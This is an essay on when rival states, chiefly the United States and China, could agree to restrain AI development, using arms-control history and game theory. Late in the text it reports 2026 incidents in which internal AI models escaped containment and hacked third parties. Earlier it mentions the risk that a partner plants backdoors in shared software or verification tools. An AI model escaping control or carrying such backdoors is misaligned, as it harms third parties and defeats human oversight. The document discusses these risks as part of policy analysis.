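# Preconditions for AI agreements between rival states that do not trust each other

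## The problem, the parties and what low trust means

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), governments accept common limits or rules for how they, and the companies under their laws, build and use AI systems. Allies can usually settle such matters through ordinary diplomacy. Two rival governments may both prefer joint restraint to a race, and race anyway, because neither can rely on the other to hold back. Negotiators know this difficulty from nuclear arms control. The rivals that matter most for AI are the United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's leading systems.

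Suppose officials in two rival states come to believe that the next generation of AI could help small groups build biological weapons, or could act in ways that no one can stop. Both governments would rather pause together than press on together. But a government that paused alone would hand over a military and economic lead, and if the other side carried on in secret, it might find out only when the lead was gone. So both press on. In a review of Andrew Kydd's book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Slantchev (2006) notes that political scientists usually assume such rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But a government with no wish to cheat can also press on because it fears that the other would cheat.

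Relations between Washington and Beijing already look much like this. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao lists dangers that both sides recognise, including loss of control over military AI and the misuse of generative models. These shared worries have rarely led to practical cooperation, she writes, because each side first asks whether a proposal helps the other. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither step limits what either country may build. At the summit where the presidents met,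 Donald Trump told other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

### The technology and its owners

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers train these systems using a program that processes enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the system's output improves. Running the finished model to get answers or actions is called inference. A frontier training run takes weeks or months, while inference goes on all the time, wherever someone has a copy of the weights and the machines to run the model.

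Both activities use compute, or processing power, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. By outside estimates, the largest models of 2023 took somewhat more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) to train. A leading AI chip of that year performed about 10^15 operations a second, so a single chip would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25. Ten thousand chips would take under twelve days at peak speed, or about a month at 40 percent of peak, which is closer to what developers get in practice.

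A frontier AI developer needs thousands of specialised chips with very fast links between them, in a building with its own cooling and enough power for a town. Proposals to limit AI often begin with compute because chips and buildings are physical and can be counted. But compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, matched American rivals with less computing power and at lower cost, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025). DeepSeek also published the weights so that anyone could download and run the model, and a limit on new training would not affect copies that already exist.

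Few companies can supply the hardware. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that frontier developers use. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, using the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Huawei designs China's main alternative, and US export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy from abroad. Private companies also own most of the large data centres: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the United States, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes AI as the first technology of such importance that no government developed or incubated. This overstates the history, since private firms built the electricity industry, but AI does differ in this way from nuclear weapons, which governments developed. A government that signs an AI agreement therefore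 promises restraint on behalf of companies it does not own.

### What low trust is, and what it is not

For an agreement, low trust means that each government expects the other to cheat if it could gain from cheating and go unnoticed. Each still expects its rival to keep a promise for as long as keeping it is more advantageous than breaking it. An agreement can survive low trust if cheating brings no gain, or if the other side would detect it in time to respond.

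Kydd's definition of mistrust is close to this one. According to E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, he defines trust as a belief that the other side will return cooperation and mistrust as a belief that it would rather exploit that cooperation, and he argues that cooperation needs at least some trust. Wheeler (2008), drawing on the philosopher Martin Hollis, uses a stricter definition. He objects that a party which always follows its own advantage can never give up the chance to exploit a partner, so trust proper requires a willingness to forgo gains. An arms agreement between rivals does not require this stricter kind of trust, but each side must believe that, under the proposed terms, complying is in the other's own interest.

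Low trust is different from hostility, and leaders can be friendly while their states distrust each other. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi Jinping held hands and briefly hugged in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and that Trump called Xi "my friend". According to the article, their governments remained at odds over advanced AI chips, and the head of Nvidia had just resigned in a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy. Trump said there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but trust of that kind lasts only while both men are in office. Conversely, enemies can be predictable. Two navies that prepare to fight each other may still follow rules to prevent collisions.

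Low trust can persist even when each side hears the other's stated intentions. Officials in the Biden administration said repeatedly that they did not want to block China's rise or its economic growth, but Chinese listeners believed the reverse, as The Diplomat (2023) describes. Americans discount Chinese statements in the same way. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Beijing and Washington don’t trust each other*, Matt Pottinger, who helped to shape China policy in the first Trump administration, compared Xi's internal calls to prepare for a long conflict with the West with his public talk of "win-win" cooperation, and saw deliberate deception. Further statements of intent would do little to reduce this distrust. Information about conduct might do more, because an outsider can in principle establish how many chips are in a building but cannot establish a rival's aims in the same way. In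 Xiao's view, AI makes even conduct hard to read because the systems are opaque and change fast, so each side fears a strategic misjudgement as well as an accident.

### Does trust come before cooperation or after it?

Several writers report that American and Chinese officials start from opposite ideas of how trust arises. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that Western security practice treats trust as something that rules, mechanisms and transparency can gradually build, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats it as a precondition for cooperation. She adds that when distrust is deep, the Chinese side often sees formal cooperation on sensitive technology as not worth the risk.

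Chinese and American experts differed over how to build trust in nuclear arms control before AI became an issue. Carnegie Endowment (2010) summarises research by Lora Saalman, who held more than twenty discussions with members of China's arms control establishment about American nuclear policy. They often told her that Americans ask for transparency first and expect trust to follow, while the Chinese want trust before transparency. Tong Zhao, then a doctoral student, drew a similar lesson from unofficial talks between experts of the two countries. His article in The Diplomat, *How to Engage China* (2011), describes an American habit of starting with small, specific issues and a Chinese habit of settling the political relationship first. CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, finds that China has put more value on declarations of intent and self-control, and the United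 States on numerical limits and detailed verification. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), Chinese officials were still telling Americans in 2024 to stabilise the political relationship before turning to nuclear issues.

Credible researchers have observed this pattern, but it is less clear how far it generalises. Most of them studied nuclear policy, and most of their informants were experts rather than the leaders who make the decisions.

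Military weakness could also explain the Chinese preference, without any difference of culture. At the time of Saalman's interviews, the United States had about 1,500 deployed warheads and China an estimated several hundred in all. Her contacts saw American demands for transparency as a possible threat to that small force, since a country that relies on hiding a few mobile missiles loses more by revealing them. *Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 Chinese text cited by War on the Rocks, described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. If weakness explains the preference, the preference should fade as China catches up, and it should appear in any government that would lose more by revealing its own capabilities than it would gain by learning about its rival's.

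Yu (2022), in *US-Soviet Top-Down Trust-Building*, observes that Moscow, like Beijing, wanted leaders to agree on strategic principles before officials settled the details. This preference did not stop Moscow from signing arms treaties with on-site inspection once the Soviet leadership wanted verified limits.

Not all Chinese writers hold the trust-first view, either. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel of the Chinese army, writes in *Trust but Talk* (2025) that trust is "not necessarily a precondition" for dialogue between the two governments, and cites the Cold War as evidence. Xiao herself calls strategic mutual trust in AI unrealistic and recommends limited technical cooperation without it. Two Americans, MacCarthy and Schonander, come close to the supposedly Chinese position. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), they would postpone red lines and release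 restrictions until confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust.

The Chinese view seems best understood as a strong tendency about what to negotiate first, with good evidence in nuclear affairs and thinner evidence in AI. It still matters in negotiations, because Chinese officials may see an American team that opens with inspections as an intelligence operation, while Americans may suspect that a Chinese team that opens with principles wants to avoid being checked.

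### Seven conditions, and a dispute about them

A negotiator who wanted the two governments to restrain AI jointly would meet roughly these conditions, in this order:

1. Restraint has to leave each government better off than a race, by its own reckoning.
2. Both governments have to accept, and know that the other accepts, that the present course of AI development is not under adequate control.
3. They have to limit something that an outsider can observe.
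4. Each has to be able to find out whether the other complies without taking its word.
5. Governments and investors have to accept losses on data centres and other assets that the agreement makes less valuable.
6. Each government has to be able to keep its promise, which means binding its own companies and agencies and, as far as possible, its successors.
7. Violations have to bring costs that outweigh the gains, including violations that run through third countries.

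Writers disagree about whether all of these are needed. Some expect that only a crisis will make an agreement possible, a view represented by an argument from the London institute Chatham House. The usual precedent is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. In Yu's account, it convinced leaders on both sides that they could not fight a nuclear war under any circumstances. In his letters over the following months, Nikita Khrushchev showed an interest in arms control talks for the first time, and a treaty banning most nuclear tests followed in 1963.

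Waiting for a crisis is risky, however, since the one in Cuba could have ended in war. There may also never be a crisis that both governments interpret the same way. Asia Society argues that AI will have no equivalent of Trinity, the first nuclear test in 1945, to focus both sides' attention. Some agreements also came about without one major crisis to prompt them. The US and Soviet navies had hundreds of dangerous encounters in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Washington proposed talks in 1967, Moscow ignored the offer for over two years, and in May 1972 the two signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which substantially reduced the number of these encounters.

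Others argue that narrow cooperation can begin while most of the large questions are still open. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from both governments to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining, so neither side would adopt a safeguard only because the other did. Xiao's list of areas for cooperation includes information about AI accidents, baseline safety principles and crisis channels. Part of the dispute comes from differences in what the cooperation is for. A ceiling on training needs verification, write-offs and enforcement, but an exchange of testing methods needs none of these, because it requires little of either side and leaves both free to race.

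### Where rivals could work together now

Even narrow cooperation can give a rival something useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, sorts the possible areas by how much a government would risk in each. Their team includes researchers from Oxford, RAND and the Safe AI Forum.

Rival states have cooperated on strategic technology before, for several reasons. They may face a risk that no state can manage alone. The state with the more advanced technology can also benefit from sharing a safeguard. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet launch would have hurt Americans too, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons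 secrets. Rivals also cooperate to reduce the chance of misunderstanding, as they did by allowing surveillance flights under the Open Skies Treaty, or to share costs, as on the International Space Station.

Against these benefits Bucknall and colleagues set four dangers:

- Safety research can make AI more capable in general, because some techniques that make a model better behaved also make it more useful.
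- The rival may gain more than the leader does.
- Joint work may expose secrets outside AI, for example when researchers model an attack on a power grid and have to describe the grid.
- A partner may do deliberate harm, such as planting a hidden flaw, or backdoor, in shared software.

The paper then applies these to four areas of work. It favourably rates research on verification, meaning methods that let one party confirm another's claims about a model or a data centre. A method for confirming how much compute a training run used probably wouldn't help anyone build a stronger model. But an inspector may learn about a site's security, and a government that helped design the method could build in a way to fake compliance. The paper suggests developing such tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw. It also borrows an idea from Open Skies, which allowed only certified sensors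 of a fixed resolution, so that each country knew in advance how much a flight could reveal.

Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or common standards for protecting model weights, also score well, because they mostly record what both sides already know. Their weakness is political, because states and companies have long used standards bodies to favour their own industries. Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations of models score lower, because computing resources meant for safety research can be used for other purposes, and tests for chemical, biological or nuclear misuse involve state secrets.

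These are reasoned judgements, not measurements, and the paper does not try to weigh the benefits of each area. Its ranking is still useful for a low-trust negotiation, because verification, which it places among the safest areas, is also one that later agreements would depend on. Rival governments have worked together on verification before. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet teams tried out methods for measuring nuclear tests at each other's sites, and this work helped advance arms control agreements. Some American and Chinese scientists also already work together on AI safety. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American papers in the field, although most American work there has no foreign co-author.

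### What the Cold War can and cannot prove

Most evidence about agreements between distrustful rivals comes from history, above all from nuclear arms control. A past case can more easily refute a claim that some condition is necessary than establish one. If two states reached and kept an agreement without the condition, it was not necessary for an agreement of that kind, but if the condition was present, it may have been essential, helpful or irrelevant. Belfer Center's *Opportunities for U.S.–China Nuclear Tension‑Reduction* uses the record to refute such a claim, arguing that nuclear restraint is possible between countries that see each other as adversaries.

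Even this modest use requires care with the word "trust". Zhou says that the Americans and Soviets had "no trust at all" but cooperated anyway. Yu, who studies much the same history, says that "a kind of mutual trust and friendship" between John F. Kennedy and Khrushchev made the 1963 test ban easier to reach. They could both be right, since the two leaders may have trusted each other not to want a nuclear war while expecting each other to cheat on a test ban. The treaty's terms fit that reading. It banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which each side could largely detect from outside, but left out underground tests, for which the two sides could not agree on inspections.

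The choice of cases can also mislead. Yu examines the Cuban missile crisis, the 1972 naval agreement and the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range nuclear missiles. He chose them because they are important, well researched, well known in China and spread over different phases of the Cold War. All three ended well for the negotiators. No one can tell which features separated success from failure without comparing them with failures, such as the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected. The missile treaty later collapsed, in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it. The cases are also few, and most involve the same two states, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Yu warns that historical analogies are always limited and sometimes dangerous as guides to the future.

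The analogy between nuclear arms control and AI is weak in several places. Satellites could count missile silos, which had only one purpose. They can also find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a finished model is a file that fits on a few disks. Governments owned the warheads they agreed to give up, whereas companies with shareholders own the frontier models. The United States and China also depend on each other commercially in a way the Cold War rivals did not. Yu puts trade between them at about $755 billion in 2021. Warheads had no peaceful commercial use, but hospitals, banks and software companies use the same kinds of chips that a limit on AI would restrict, so the limit would affect them from the day it took effect.

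## Working out when restraint pays for both sides

The first of the seven conditions is that each government expects to do better under a joint limit on AI than in a race. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A negotiator who has guessed what Washington and Beijing want can use simple games to work out how much confidence, patience and detection an agreement would need, though game theory cannot show whether the guess is right.

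### From a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game

Suppose two governments each choose between restraining their AI developers and racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) assign payoffs to this choice based on how they think supporters of a race see it. They define AGI as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Each government gets 3 if both restrain their developers and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each government therefore does better by racing, whether its rival restrains its developers (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2 although both could have had 3.

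Swapping the two highest payoffs gives each government 4 if both restrain and 3 if it races alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. A government still does best to race if its rival races, but it now does best to restrain if its rival restrains, so its best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do.

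| Payoff to one government | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Assurance game with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest probability of a restrained rival at which restraint pays | none | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. In the assurance game, restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, so p must be at least 2/3. Suppose a safeguard raises the payoff for restraining alone from 0 to 1. It might be a reserve of idle chips that the government could switch on, or better defences against AI-assisted attacks. Restraint is then worth 4p + (1 − p), and the required p falls to 1/2. The government can restrain with less confidence in the rival, even if the rival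 is no more honest than before, because it loses less if the rival races.

The required confidence can also be very high in an assurance game. If joint restraint were worth only 3.1, barely more than racing alone, a government with no safeguards would need to be about 95 percent sure that its rival would show restraint too.

The danger of losing control of AI can turn the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game, even if governments think such a disaster is unlikely. Suppose that a government racing alone has a probability q of losing control of the system it builds, and that it considers this as bad as being left behind, with a payoff of 0. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − q) instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from joint restraint once q exceeds 1/4. If the government gives loss of control a payoff of −4 instead, joint restraint is better once q exceeds 1/8.

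Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the assurance game in three steps. They lower the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1, because haste makes catastrophes more likely. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead might not bring dominance. Joint restraint and racing alone are then both worth 3, so a government would restrain itself only if it were certain its rival would too. Finally, they raise the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation reduces the dangers further. Their conclusion depends on this last step, and nobody has measured the benefits it assumes. They ask readers to give the numbers little weight beyond their order.

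### Why states that only want safety may still race

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains how countries can end up in an arms race that none of them wants, because much of what makes one state safer makes others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could threaten any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. An American data centre built as insurance against a Chinese lead may look just as threatening from Beijing.

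Jervis thinks the main driver of such races is the harm a state would suffer if it alone held back. A state that can survive being cheated does not have to guess what its rival will do, because it can wait and respond. He mentions the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought catastrophe would then be nearly certain, and this difference alone could have divided them over the programme.

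A state can therefore benefit from making its rival less vulnerable. Jervis notes that around 1960 some American analysts argued that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack, since it would then have less reason to strike first. He also favours inspection, and splitting one large exchange into many small ones so that neither side loses much if the other cheats at any one step.

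Governments may also fail to consider joint restraint. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and recommended building. He did not mention the possibility that neither would.

More fear of a race does not always make agreement easier. If each government considers a joint race the worst outcome, worse even than restraining itself while the other races, they are playing the game called Chicken. Each then has a reason to appear committed to racing so that the other gives way. A government that publicly dismisses the dangers of AI could win concessions from one that publicly fears them.

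### Patience and the speed of detection

Governments choose repeatedly between restraint and racing, and they can respond later if the other side cheats now. The political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued in 1985 that cooperation without a higher authority depends mainly on how far the parties' interests conflict, how much they care about future dealings and how many parties there are. Governments can change all three. For example, two states that trade with each other can link their agreements so that cheating on one endangers the others.

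Concern for the future makes reciprocity possible. In the strategy Tit for Tat, a player cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod (2000) explains that this can support cooperation even between egoists, as long as they do not know when the game will end. If they knew, each would expect the other to cheat in the final round, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

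This example shows how the patience needed for restraint depends on how quickly cheating is detected. Each quarter, a government gets R = 3 if both sides restrain, T = 5 if it cheats while the other restrains, and P = 1 if both race. It values a payoff one quarter away at a fraction d of the same payoff now. This discount factor reflects impatience and any chance that the relationship will end. If the government starts to cheat, its rival finds out after k quarters and races from then on.

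A government that complies forever gets a total value of R/(1 − d). A cheat gets T for k quarters and P ever after, which adds up to [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good when

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With d = 0.9, the agreement can tolerate a detection lag of six quarters, since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 about 0.48. Complying is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 if the rival detects it after six quarters and 30.9 if detection takes seven. With d = 0.7, the agreement can tolerate a lag of only one quarter, because 0.7^2 is 0.49. A government with that discount factor values a payoff a year away at less than 25% of its face value.

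The gain from cheating matters as much as patience does:

| Cheating payoff per quarter | Longest tolerable lag, d = 0.9 | Longest tolerable lag, d = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 quarters | 3 quarters |
| 5 | 6 quarters | 1 quarter |
| 9 | 2 quarters | none |

So if officials come to believe that winning a race is dangerous, they can accept slower and less intrusive inspection.

The discount factor may be low for AI, partly because politicians think about the next election and partly because a breakthrough could end the contest and make the agreement worthless. Suppose a patient government, with d = 0.9, puts the chance of such a breakthrough at 10 percent per quarter. Its effective discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the tolerable lag falls from six quarters to three.

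### When punishment would come too late

The model's largest omission is the possibility that cheating produces a lead so decisive that the rival can no longer punish it. The calculation assumes that once the rival finds out, both sides race and the cheat's payoff falls to 1. If cheating brought permanent dominance instead, the cheat could keep its 5 per quarter forever, and no amount of patience would protect the agreement.

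Even a small chance of securing permanent dominance before the rival finds out can make cheating worthwhile. With d = 0.9 and a detection lag of six quarters, the chance has to exceed only about 6 percent. If the rival can detect cheating within one quarter, it has to exceed 44 percent. Fast detection is therefore much more valuable when governments believe in decisive leads. Breakout time, the time a cheat needs to reach the forbidden capability, also becomes as important as the detection lag.

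The model also assumes that detection never produces a false alarm, although a mistaken accusation could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. It treats each country as a single player, without companies, ministries or future governments. And it takes the payoffs as fixed, although an AI accident could change a government's preferences within a week. Jervis's later article *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation* criticizes this whole line of work for neglecting how preferences form and change, and how often states really are in a prisoner's dilemma.

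Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is more pessimistic about repeated play. He is right that the standard results require patient players, endless repetition and actions that everyone can observe, but his evidence that AI development does not meet these conditions is thin. He relies partly on the war in Ukraine, where both armies went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on weapons governance. But Russia and Ukraine were already fighting and had no drone agreement to keep. His article is also a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

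### Signals that a cheat would not send

In an assurance game, a government willing to restrain itself if its rival does the same has to convince the rival of this. Andrew Kydd, whose definition of mistrust appears in the previous section, has studied how it might do so. Verbal assurances do not help much, because a government that meant to exploit its rival would give the same ones. A costly signal can help, meaning a step that a trustworthy government would risk but a government planning to cheat would not. Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who accepted a missile treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and then in December 1988 announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops.

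Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Beijing would keep an agreement. Beijing then opens a large data centre to foreign inspectors. If a trustworthy Beijing would do this 80 percent of the time and an untrustworthy one 20 percent, Washington should now be 80 percent confident, which is above the 2/3 that the assurance game requires. But if an untrustworthy Beijing would do it 60 percent of the time, perhaps because the data centre is old, Washington's confidence should rise only to about 57 percent. The same calculation applies to American gestures. A signal can also be too risky to send, because a government that fears exploitation will not give away what it would need if it were exploited.

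### A long future makes bargaining harder

Many agreements are possible, and each side will prefer some to others. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models cooperation in two phases. States first bargain over the terms, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each can break them. Earlier theorists had concluded that states are more likely to cooperate when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Fearon accepts that this makes an agreement easier to enforce, but finds that it also gives each state a reason to hold out for better terms, because the terms will last longer.

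Suppose that in the repeated game a government can sign today and get 3 per quarter, or hold out, race at 1 per quarter for a while, and then get terms worth 3.5 per quarter. With a discount factor of d = 0.9, it gains by holding out for two quarters if it is confident the other side will then give in. With d = 0.7, it loses by holding out for even one. A patient government is therefore slower to sign, although it is a better partner once it has signed. If both governments are patient and each expects the other to give in, they race while they negotiate.

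Fearon thinks this explains the early Cold War arms competition better than the older theory. The same argument implies that negotiators who present an AI agreement as a permanent settlement of the balance between the United States and China raise the stakes of every clause. A short agreement with a fixed renewal date would lower the stakes, but each side would worry more about cheating as that date approached. An agreement that renews automatically unless one party objects well in advance might ease both problems.

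### Leader and follower: the Baruch Plan of 1946

All these games treat the two governments as equals, but in 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier representing President Truman, presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the control system was working.

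Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would ban the bomb first, destroy all stocks within three months, and settle the details of control afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto.

Moscow had several reasons to reject Baruch's terms. Inspectors looking for uranium would have opened a closed country, and might also have found targets for American bombers. Countries friendly to the United States would probably have had a majority in the new authority, and the Soviet Union would have had no veto. Throughout the transition the United States would have kept its bombs while the Soviet Union gave up its secrecy and its own programme. If the plan had collapsed halfway, only Moscow would have restrained itself. Even if it had succeeded, only American scientists would have known how to build a bomb. Washington had a similar worry about Gromyko's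 proposal, under which it would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

In December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It got no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The order of the steps may not have been decisive. Stalin had set up a crash programme in August 1945, and he might have refused any plan that left him without a bomb. Some critics suspect that Baruch insisted on the veto clause knowing that Moscow would reject it. Still, the episode shows that a process that ends in equal obligations can expose one side to more risk along the way.

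The same difficulty would arise with AI. If the two countries froze development today, China would remain in second place permanently. If that is worth 2.5 to Beijing, and racing while the United States holds back is worth 3, Beijing would race however much it trusted Washington. To agree to a freeze, it would need something more, such as access to chips or a share in the benefits of the most advanced models. If the agreement instead set a ceiling well above what either country has now, China could catch up to the ceiling, and Washington would need a reason to give up its lead.

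A leader can go first at less risk than a follower can. *America First* (2026), an essay on Substack, asks whether the United States could slow down on its own, on the premise that no other country can produce a frontier model. If the premise is right, a short American pause would carry little risk and be a costly signal of the kind Kydd describes. But the lead may be smaller than it looks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a follower can train its own system on a leading model's answers (distillation) or steal the model's weights, and that no AI company can yet prevent a capable state from stealing them. These methods make a pause riskier, but they also make it harder to turn a lead into dominance, so they weaken the case for racing too.

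### The case for racing to keep a lead

Many serious people think the United States should try to stay ahead rather than agree to restraint. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, block its adversaries' access to chips, use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually even the coalition's worst adversaries would find it better to join than to compete. Tegmark (2024) quotes the proposal at length in *The Hopium Wars* in order to attack it. Also in 2024, an official commission on relations with China advised the US Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

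The case for racing, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out fairly before arguing against it, rests on four beliefs: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it alone could dominate everyone else; it matters a great deal who that is, because an authoritarian government might use such power to end free elections for good; and the rival is already racing or soon will be. Goldstein and Salib call the race misguided in an essay for Lawfare, but they accept that coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out against an opponent with unassailable AI-powered forces.

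Supporters also answer the objection about safety by arguing that slowing frontier development might slow safety work too, because researchers learn how to control advanced systems partly by studying them and may soon use them to do the research. They add that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down to take precautions and still be ahead, which a country level with its rival could not do.

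### The case against

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argues that winning the race to AGI would be worth nothing. He calls it a "suicide race" because he expects companies to learn to build AGI before anyone learns to control it, in which case both countries lose whoever finishes first. If he is right, racing while the other side holds back is worth no more than holding back while the other side races, and a government that understood this would hold back without a treaty. He proposes that the United States and China each adopt national safety standards out of self-interest. These would allow AI that people can control and prohibit AGI until its developers could show that they could control it. The two governments would harmonise their rules and press other countries to adopt them only after that.

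Tegmark's conclusion depends on his estimate that a solution to the control problem is very unlikely to arrive in time. He bases this estimate on his knowledge of the field, not on measurement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need a weaker premise because they list five routes to catastrophe, and technical progress on control would block only one. The others include misuse of AGI by the people who control it and a preventive war by the side that is losing. Preventing them depends largely on laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also dispute the claim that a race helps safety research, arguing that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems.

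Critics of racing also doubt that a small lead would bring dominance. Dominance might take a lead of many generations, and a rival that feared defeat could use theft or sabotage to keep the gap small. Supporters of racing reply that once AI systems can do AI research, progress could speed up so much that a lead of a few months becomes very wide. Neither side can settle this from current evidence. But a government that raced while progress was that fast would have the least time to check whether it still controlled its own systems.

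Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a government should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, and worry that a government that races out of fear of its rival would cause the rival to race too. They cite research from 2025 that found no good evidence, in public rhetoric or investment, that China was racing to AGI. That may have changed since, and a country short of advanced chips might look restrained without having chosen to be.

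The main disagreement is over whether a government should fear losing control of AI more than it fears domination by a rival. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely and Chinese dominance would last forever will choose to race, without making a logical error. Events in 2026 have given some support to those who fear loss of control more. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, cites internal AI models that escaped containment and hacked third parties, and it argues that the United States and China could together create the time needed for work on control. These incidents show that developers do not fully control their current systems, but not how likely the winner of a race would be to lose control of a much stronger one.

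### Companies make the same calculation

AI companies also make their restraint depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

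This is how a player in an assurance game behaves when holding back alone would put it at a disadvantage. But if every leading developer followed the same rule and they were all closely matched, none would pause, however worried they were. One company's policy is limited evidence about governments, and a company that only wanted to avoid losing sales might have made the same change. In September 2026, according to the news agency ANI, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Of these, Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, which it could adopt without falling behind. OpenAI then pledged to do the same.

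### How to judge whether restraint pays

A negotiator can begin by checking which outcomes a government has compared. If its analysis covers winning, losing and a joint race but leaves out joint restraint, as the British memorandum of 1903 did, the government has not yet judged whether restraint would serve it better. The negotiator can then ask whether the government would choose restraint if the other side's compliance were guaranteed. A government that would still prefer to race is in a prisoner's dilemma, and only the threat of later losses will hold it to an agreement. If it would prefer restraint, the remaining problem is confidence that the other side will comply, which inspection and costly signals can improve. Officials have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate their willingness to restrain, so their spending, their treatment of their own companies and the risks they accept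 for an agreement are better evidence than their speeches.

Each government has to be better off staying in the agreement than leaving it, at every stage. An agreement fails this test if one side would do better by leaving halfway through, even if both would gain at the end. Typical signs of failure are that the leading state offers only a freeze, the trailing state will discuss limits only after it has caught up, or each side's proposals always require the other to move first.

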